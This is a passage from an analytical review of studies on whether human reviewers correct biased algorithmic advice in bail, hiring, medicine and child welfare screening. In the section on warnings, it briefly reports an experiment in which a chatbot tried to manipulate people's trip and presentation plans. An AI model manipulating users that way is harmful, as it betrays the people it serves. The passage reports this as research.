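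The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of violent crime is high. It uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

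Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the court assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them for the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see which numbers were coming up, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

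In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes also told the judge how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. In theory, a reviewer needs relevant information that the model lacks and the authority to use it, and a judge in this position has both.

The early analyses cover 1,891 people and count only each person's first arrest. White men made up 40% of them and non-white men 39%. There were only 400 women.

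### Outcomes that nobody sees

If the judge releases someone on a signature bond and the person commits a crime, the decision was a false negative, and the court records show it. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it, so the records can't show which bail decisions were needless (the false positives). Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects nearly every study of judges' decisions that uses court records.

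In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used random assignment to get around this problem. Suppose that 700 in every 1,000 arrestees would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment makes it about the same in the group with the score and the group without. Suppose also that the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people without the score and 550 with it. The court can count both because it sees who got a signature bond and committed no crime.

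The judge must therefore have set needless bail for 140 people without the score and 150 with it. If the unknown number were 650 instead of 700, the totals would be 90 and 100. The increase is 10 either way. In symbols, where FP is the share of cases that are false positives and TN the share that are true negatives:

FP(with score) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

The trial can thus show whether the score changed the number of needless bail decisions, but not how many there were. Its estimates also rely on the assumption that the score affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the bail decision. Imai and colleagues note that this assumption could fail, for example, if the score also led the judge to order monitoring or other conditions.

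The method can also compare the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations, although the score never decided a case alone. Where the score recommended bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome is on record. Where both chose bail, the decisions cancel out. The only unknown cases are those where the score recommended a signature bond and the judge set bail, about 7% to 9% of the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the score could have had in those cases, which gives a range instead of a single figure.

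### What the score did to decisions

Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not have the printout and in about 24% when they did, so they did not simply follow it. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures, the recommendation was for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%, with or without the printout.

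The score did not significantly change judges' error rates, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The same was true for white, non-white, male and female arrestees considered separately. Having the score also did not make judges better at choosing when to override a recommendation of bail.

That comparison shows how a score affects a judge's decisions. The question of human review is closer to what a judge adds to a score, and the results there are more favourable. The score alone would have led to more needless bail, particularly for non-white arrestees. Its total error rate for new crimes and new violent crimes was also significantly higher than the judge's for this group. For white arrestees, some of the differences were not statistically significant.

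Whether this makes the judge better overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with the harm it might have prevented. For missed court dates, judges deciding without the score were preferable if one needless bail decision counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the score alone.

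This is some of the best evidence that a reviewer can protect a disadvantaged group from a model's harsh scores in real decisions. It is not conclusive, because finding a significant result for one group but not another does not show that the groups differ. The judges also achieved the same results without the printout, so the county could have provided the same protection by not using the score.

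Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judges, in every subgroup. Newer models may do better, but any model given only these inputs would lack the information that judges hear in court.

### Race and gender in Dane County

Imai and colleagues looked directly at disparities. Their published counts give the following shares of arrestees who had to post cash bail:

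| Group | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 percentage points. But these figures are not adjusted for differences in risk, and there were so few women that the change could be due to chance.

For a fairer comparison, Imai and colleagues sorted people by how they would respond to bail. Some would offend whatever the judge decided, some would stay out of trouble either way, and bail would prevent the rest from offending. A fair judge should treat a man and a woman of the same type alike. Nobody can see which type a person is, so the researchers estimated it from recorded facts such as age, charges and past convictions. This assumes that the judge knew nothing else that predicts behaviour, which is doubtful when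 lawyers mention jobs and families. The results were largely similar when the researchers relaxed the assumption, but less certain for women.

On this measure, judges were already more likely to set bail for men than for women of the same type, and the score appeared to increase the difference even though it ignores gender. The increase was statistically significant for violent crime, except among people who would not offend anyway. The score seemed to make judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk, so it did not help them identify which women were safe to release.

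Imai and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the score on racial differences, which they examined only among men. This offers limited reassurance, because a rough calculation from the raw counts puts the change in the gap between white and non-white men anywhere from a narrowing of 10 points to a widening of 8. Even if the score had no effect, any existing racial disparity would remain.

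The final results, which draw on the whole trial, are clearer. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. They found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Their summary gives no result for gender, so the early finding remains unconfirmed.

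Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score predicted behaviour poorly, since people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently because of it. If so, even an excellent judge with an excellent score could have done little to reduce crime through bail decisions, but could still have spared people from paying bail needlessly.

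*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo by a county manager (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the score for eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report. Green's proposal would have required the county to wait for the evidence.

### Why the court and the laboratory differ

Green and Chen found that a score widened racial differences, while the Dane County trial did not. Both results can be right. Green and Chen's online participants saw only a profile and a score, so the score could easily influence them. Judges have more information, including a police report and what two lawyers tell them, and the Dane County judges changed their decisions so little that any racial effect was likely to be small. A score that judges trusted more could have a larger racial effect.

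The court trial deserves more weight as evidence of how a risk score affects judges, because the judges in it made real decisions. But it covered only Dane County and tested one simple formula, which many of today's models do not resemble. Researchers can use records of judges' overrides in other places to check whether Dane County is typical, although the cause of a disparity is harder to identify without random assignment.

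For face matching, laboratory experiments remain the better source on how often reviewers catch errors, because researchers know who is in each photograph. Police forces often never learn that a rejected candidate was the right person. The obvious next experiment would combine the two designs described here by asking working police operators to judge equally difficult pairs of faces from several ethnic groups, with false "same person" verdicts attached.

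## Experiments that change how the review is done

Most of the experiments described so far changed the advice but not the review procedure. Others have changed the procedure, for example by making people decide before they see the model's answer. Two large tests with group-biased advice come from hiring and lending rather than medicine or policing. Their results may not carry over, because a recruiter comparing two applications can't gather more evidence the way a doctor can by examining a patient or a detective can by checking an alibi. But both tests measured whether the final decisions disadvantaged a group, which most of the clinical trials did not.

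### A fair model and a discriminatory one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In early 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

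That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

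Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic model, they favoured men instead and discriminated against Italians.

The model's bias affected the professionals' decisions even though they often ignored its advice. When the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either model. An organisation that saw so many overrides might conclude that its human review was working.

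Gillis and colleagues' theory predicts that a model ignoring group membership will not change a reviewer's own bias. That fits the result for nationality but not for gender. The professionals had rated gender as the least important characteristic, so their preference on gender may have been weaker and easier to give up.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole profession, but their answers suggest that an organisation should not assume its reviewers see correcting bias as part of the job. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the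 impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and potential biases, a measure the experiment did not test.

### Résumés with a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people in the United States, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Two applicants were White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included two men from one group and one from the other.

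The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred White applicants. A severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

| Recommendations | AI favoured White applicants | Participants favoured White applicants |
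|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and went against the severe bias in only about 10% of choices, or about 15% for low-status jobs. Rating the advice as poor quality gave participants only limited protection. Among those who did, a severe bias against White applicants for high-status jobs still shifted choices by about 45 percentage points.

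The applicants were equally qualified, so the AI acted as a tie-breaker, and participants had no evidence that any particular recommendation was wrong. A radiologist who can see a tumour has a much better reason to disagree with a model. But many real decisions are close, such as whether to require bail from someone with a mixed record. In these cases, a biased model could influence reviewers even if none of its recommendations looked unreasonable.

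Wilson and colleagues also studied the effect of taking an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. People sort words or pictures as quickly as they can, and their speed indicates how strongly they associate, for example, White people with high status. Some participants took the test before choosing applicants and others afterwards. Taking it first increased the selection of applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%.

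This result is tentative. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant. The effect was also on participants' choices in general, and Wilson and colleagues do not report that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices.

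### Deciding first and forced pauses

"Cognitive forcing" steps make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One made participants decide before they saw the AI's answer, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Deciding first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own towards it (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024).

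Together, the three designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing only its answer and an explanation. They helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who do not. If this holds in hospitals, how well the designs protect a patient would depend partly on whether the doctor enjoys that kind of work.

That experiment did not involve bias against a group. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), Vejandla and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with biased advice and found that it failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. One possible reason is that making people think helps most when they can reach a confident answer on their own, which may be hard in an emergency.

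*AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. People accepted 72% of the chatbot's steered recommendations without a warning and 54% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When people also had to reply to the warning in writing, there was no detectable improvement over no warning. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that requiring more effort from reviewers improves their review.

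Extra work can discourage people from correcting errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

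An organisation that looked only at accuracy might therefore adopt a procedure that lowers the catch rate. Many organisations would find it natural to ask for a written reason only when a doctor or officer overrides a model. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that this would push reviewers towards agreeing with the model. Requiring a reason either way would remove the imbalance but add paperwork.

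Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The amount may have been too small, or the task too hard for extra effort to matter. People with negative attitudes towards AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Displayed uncertainty and known failures

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested a much cheaper change. In the first of the experiments described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, students classified 60 images of tissue as positive or negative for a disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 images and the wrong one for the other 10, which all had the same mix of cells. This is a simple version of a model that fails for one kind of patient.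 The only difference between the groups was what the researchers told them about the AI beforehand:

| Information about the AI | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 71% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 80% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 87% |

The second and third messages mean the same thing. However, only the message about errors produced a statistically significant improvement over no information, and only in the second half of the images the AI got wrong. All three groups did about equally well on the images the AI got right, so the warning did not make participants reject correct advice.

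A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The catch rate rose from about 70% to 83%. In a third experiment, people who had received this warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

Participants who received no information about accuracy guessed the AI's error rate quite well, putting it at 22% on average when it was 17%. They knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and still followed it, perhaps because they could not tell from an overall rate which answers to doubt. An overall rate also hides bias, since an AI that is "80% correct" could be wrong about every image of one type and right about all the rest. A hospital that wanted to protect a particular group would have to display the model's error rate for that group, or a rating for each recommendation like the traffic lights that Qazi and colleagues showed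 to physicians.

The hiring and lending study comes closest to testing whether telling reviewers about a known bias helps. The professionals learned that the generic model took gender and nationality into account, and they followed it as much as the fair one. The warning about tissue images may have worked better because participants could check the answer by looking at the cells, whereas the professionals could not prove from an application that the model had underrated a woman. If so, warnings will help most when reviewers have good evidence of their own. A doctor who can order another test may benefit more from a warning than an officer comparing two similar faces.

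Practice with a model's failures might teach reviewers more than a warning, but exposure to errors is not enough. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. The type of error mattered much more, with people catching 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Training reviewers to notice a biased diagnosis may therefore require teaching them more medicine, such as how a rash looks on dark skin, as well as more about AI.

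### A second reviewer

Suppose two people check each match separately and either can reject it. If each catches 80% of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 20% of 20%, or 4%, will get past both. The EU's two-person rule for face identification relies on this logic.

The extra check does not necessarily make the groups more equal. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 80% of the model's errors in group A and 50% in group B left 20 people wrongly flagged in A and 200 in B. A second reviewer with the same catch rates would reduce these numbers to 4 and 100, sparing 116 people. The difference between the groups would fall from 180 to 96, but the ratio would rise from 10 to 25 because the second reviewer would also catch a smaller share of the errors in group B.

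Requiring two reviewers to approve each match also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer mistakenly rejects 10% of correct matches, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject 19%. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds little protection but still takes time.

In Phillips and colleagues' study, an examiner and an algorithm together outperformed two examiners. A second reviewer is therefore likely to help more if they make mistakes on different faces, or use different evidence, than if they have the same training and the same two photographs as the first.

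A colleague can also talk a reviewer out of a correct decision. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation designed partly to test whether another person could sway clinicians from their initial decision, potentially towards an unsafe treatment. This risk is a good reason to have both reviewers record an opinion before they confer, as Cheshire Constabulary's staff do.

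### Choosing which cases people see

When a model handles thousands of cases a day, people may have time to review only a few. One solution is to let the model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This makes sense for ordinary errors, but a biased model can be confidently wrong. If it has learned to classify a group's symptoms as harmless, it may never send those patients' cases to a reviewer.

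Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested a different way to choose, in an audit published in August. The method scores each applicant twice, first normally and then as if they belonged to the group that the model favours. The bias in a decision is:

Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

The model scores an applicant's real record and the same record with sex, race and age group switched. One applicant scored 28 and was rejected, but would have scored 66 and passed with the switched record. Barach counts such a person as harmed. Reviewers start with the decisions where the switch makes the biggest difference.

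The test used census records instead of real job applications, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. Barach trained a model on these records and ran the audit on 14,653 that the model had not seen. About 0.9%, or 132 people, were harmed. The table combines the audit's results with an illustrative review time of five minutes per case:

| Share reviewed | Cases | Hours of review | Harmed people found |
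|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 147 | 12 | 66 (50%) |
| 5% | 733 | 61 | 73 (55%) |
| 34% | 4,982 | 415 | 106 (80%) |
| 54% | 7,913 | 659 | 119 (90%) |

Reviewing 5% of cases at random would have found only 6% of the harmed people. Choosing cases because the applicant was in a disadvantaged group did no better, since the model had not changed the outcome for most of those applicants. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first 1% of cases reviewed. Reviewing the next 586 cases finds only about seven more harmed people, and finding most of the rest takes hundreds of hours.

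These figures show how to use limited review time, but they provide little evidence about finding bias in general, because Barach defines harm by the same switch that the method uses to search for it. An organisation could list everyone whose rejection would become an acceptance after the switch, and so find all 132 people without ranking anyone.

Some bias is harder to address because the switch cannot reveal it. In these records, education and working hours also differ between men and women, so a model can disadvantage women without using their sex. When Barach reversed every decision that the switch had changed, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. In a second test, on criminal justice records, the same correction raised Black defendants' rate of favourable risk ratings from 65% of White defendants' rate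 to 70%.

No human reviewers took part in the audit. If reviewers corrected half of the harmful decisions in the top 5%, they would help about 27% of the people harmed, not 55%. The explanation with each case might make reviewers more likely to act, but that would need testing.

The method also requires a model whose inputs include group characteristics. It could work for a hospital risk score that includes age and sex. Chest X-rays and photographs of faces have no separate field for race or sex that an auditor could change, so radiology departments and police identification units would need another way to choose cases.

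### What the changes cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. A 30-second pause before each of 100 X-rays would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Asking the radiologist to report every image unaided first could use up most of the time the software was supposed to save. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that emergency doctors need to be both accurate and quick. A procedure that suits a routine scan could therefore be dangerous in an emergency.

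*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the designs that best reduced overreliance on AI frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance. Staff under pressure may look for shortcuts, such as entering a placeholder answer to reveal the model's. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing designs made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who can start ignoring warnings when they see too many. Experiments that last less than an hour are unlikely to detect such fatigue.

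A more suspicious reviewer may also reject good advice. The professionals in the hiring and lending study overrode the models so often that they earned no more with AI than without it. In medicine, a reviewer who rejects good advice could miss a tumour that the software had correctly marked.

### What clinicians and police have tried

Researchers have tested some of these changes with clinicians, but mostly on written cases. The ratings in Qazi and colleagues' study helped physicians resist ordinary errors, and the flags in Adam and colleagues' study may have reduced the influence of group bias. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, all the doctors recorded a diagnosis before they saw the model's, so we can't tell from it whether deciding first helped.

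Recommendations for hospitals go beyond the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises training clinicians to assess the patient independently first, to pause when the AI contradicts what they see at the bedside, and to practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. All three are sensible, but the paper did not test them. Vejandla and colleagues' result suggests that a method that reduces ordinary errors may not reduce bias.

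There is even less evidence from policing. The participants in Phillips and colleagues' study included professional face examiners, but they worked on a research test, not live cases. Cheshire's double check is already part of routine work, so testing it by planting known false matches in the queue would take little extra effort. The test would show whether the second reviewer narrows the gap between ethnic groups in how often false matches are caught, or repeats the first reviewer's mistakes.

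## Records of real decisions in hospitals, courts and child welfare

Researchers can also use records of real decisions, which contain no planted errors, to compare a model's advice with what people then did. These records cover many more decisions than most experiments, but researchers can rarely tell from them which advice was wrong.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals offer patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for this help. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

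The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost over a year, using the previous year's insurance claims but not race. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, which makes cost look like a reasonable substitute for need, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that distrust or doctors' own bias may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

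A model that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The hospital could easily have missed this because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so checking the model's predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong.

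### What the doctors changed

The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' records and a prompt to consider enrolling them. These doctors seem well placed to correct the model, since they could see a patient's illnesses as well as the score.

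Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those whom other rules would have selected. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the yearly records in the study, and each simulated rule selected the same number.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Original score alone | 18.3% |
| Actual decisions, with doctors reviewing the score | 19.2% |
| Sickest patients at each level of the original score | 26.9% |
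| Sickest patients, ignoring the original score | 29.2% |

In the first row, patients are picked at random, but the number enrolled at each score level is unchanged. The last two rows use a model that the researchers trained to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost.

The doctors raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points, or about 12 of roughly 1,300 enrolments, which could easily be chance. Keeping the same number of places at each score level but giving them to the sickest patients would have raised it by 8.6 points (third row), about ten times as much.

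The records don't show why. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. A doctor considering one patient also can't see the racial make-up of the whole programme. Even a doctor who could see it might have been reassured, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 19.2% of those enrolled. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as where a patient's practice was, so some of the decisions were not really made by doctors.

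Changing what the model predicted reduced the bias much more than doctors' review did. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The comparison with doctors comes from a single hospital, but the case for repairing the model there instead of relying on review is strong.

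### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The doctors in Obermeyer's study left a model's bias mostly unchanged. Judges in Kentucky seem to have created a disparity by the way they departed from a model's advice.

In 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. If judges had always followed this advice, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation. The rate rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%.

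In a 2019 working paper, the economist Alex Albright studied which defendants benefited. According to the summary in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the racial gap in incarceration grew after the change, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode the recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) adds that the resulting bail decisions were more unequal than both the judges' earlier decisions and the recommendations.

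Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score and the same recommendation for release. If judges set bail for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white ones, their overrides create a gap of 10 percentage points that was not in the recommendations. A gap can also arise when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, if judges follow the lenient recommendations less often in counties where a larger share of defendants are Black.

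Two defendants with the same score may differ in ways a judge can see, so a higher override rate for Black defendants does not by itself prove prejudice. But the score could also be biased. If heavier policing has given Black defendants longer records for the same behaviour, they may pose less risk than white defendants with the same score, and the overrides would be even less fair than they look.

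Judges may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation protects judges, who may receive less blame for a released defendant's crime if they followed official advice. Hardly anyone blames a judge for jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, since nobody can identify that person. Albright's results suggest that judges were less willing to rely on this protection when the defendant was Black.

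### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

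Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to receive high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The working paper version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported that judges systematically treated young defendants more leniently despite their high risk. A judge could agree that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust, so these judges were not necessarily correcting the score's predictions.

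If a judge overrides an algorithm to be lenient with a young defendant who later reoffends, counting the override as a mistake would misunderstand what the judge was trying to do. It would be equally doubtful to count it as a correction of bias, because a judge who gives weight to youth may help one disadvantaged group while leaving a racial disparity unchanged, or may worsen that disparity by excusing white defendants for their youth more often than others.

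The evidence on race is mixed. Bacon's Rebellion's *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a blog post about an early version of the study, reports no evidence that racial disparities increased statewide, but says the result differed among the judges most likely to use the scores. In the abstract of a later talk (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021), Stevenson said the researchers had documented racial disparities in both the score and how it was applied. Virginia is therefore weaker evidence than Kentucky that discretion adds racial disparity, but good evidence that reviewers can have aims other than catching a model's errors.

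### Screening calls in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, county staff who handle reports about children have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). It uses county data, such as records of past contact with child welfare services, courts and jails, to score each report from 1 to 20. The original version predicted whether a child would be reported again or placed in foster care within two years.

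A call worker gathers information, recommends whether to investigate and then runs the tool. A supervisor sees the score and makes the decision. The highest-risk reports go to investigation by default, and a supervisor has to approve any exception. State law already requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, so the score mainly affects reports of neglect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a technical fault that gave some families the wrong score. The tool's database queries sometimes returned zero for information that was on file. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a family fell under the default. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

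Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After investigators visited these families, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the workers recognised real problems, particularly since the investigators don't see the score.

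Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports displayed as high-risk defaults, and 57% of those given that label by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of recognising overestimates. Missed overestimates can lead to intrusive and unnecessary investigations, so reviewers who mainly catch scores that are too low protect children from neglect better than they protect families from false alarms.

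De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the details of the call and could open the county's records, where the missing information was still correct. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. New staff who had always had a score might not do as well.

However, this study tested whether workers caught corrupted data, not whether they caught bias. The "correct" score was the one the same model would have produced with the right inputs. If the model treats poor or Black families unfairly even when its inputs are right, comparing the score with the records won't reveal a discrepancy. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities in decisions, but they did not report whether workers caught wrong scores equally often for Black and white families.

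### The racial gap under the score and after review

Cheng and colleagues addressed bias more directly. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report with a score of 15 or more. They originally put the gap between Black and white children at 20 percentage points under the score alone and 9 points after the workers' decisions. The county then supplied better data, with fewer errors in how it identified individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*", reran the study and found:

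| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 1.18 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 1.16 |

The difference and the ratio are both much smaller after review than under the score alone. The threshold matters, since a threshold of 15 would have led to investigations of nearly 60% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. But Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 10 to 20 in the original data, and the workers' decisions produced a smaller gap at every threshold.

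These figures measure how often the county investigates each group, not how often it does so wrongly. If one group's children are at greater risk, some of the difference may be justified.

The gap could also have shrunk without the workers recognising which scores were unfair. If they had reversed a random 30% of the score's decisions in each group, a gap of 17.9 points would have shrunk to 17.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.3), or about 7.2 points, which is almost exactly the gap observed. Random reversals pull both groups' rates towards 50%, and so towards each other, whether or not the reversals are right.

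The original data allow a closer look. The following percentages come from Cheng and colleagues' published totals:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more, but workers did not investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Score below 15, but workers investigated | 45% | 40% |

Workers overrode a slightly smaller share of high scores for Black children than for white children. Among children with lower scores, they investigated a larger share of the Black children. The overall gap shrank because the score put so many more Black children above the threshold, where an override could only help them avoid an investigation. The workers' decisions don't prove that they treated Black families worse, since Black children above the threshold may have had higher scores on average. But workers could have narrowed the gap without being any better at spotting unfair scores for Black families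 than for white ones.

### What the workers knew

The workers' explanations are better evidence that their overrides were not random. Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors in July 2021.

The biggest gap in the tool's information was that it scored a family's history but not the allegation the caller had just made, so a serious allegation about a family with little history could receive a low score. In one case, a caller reported that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the worker planned to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before.

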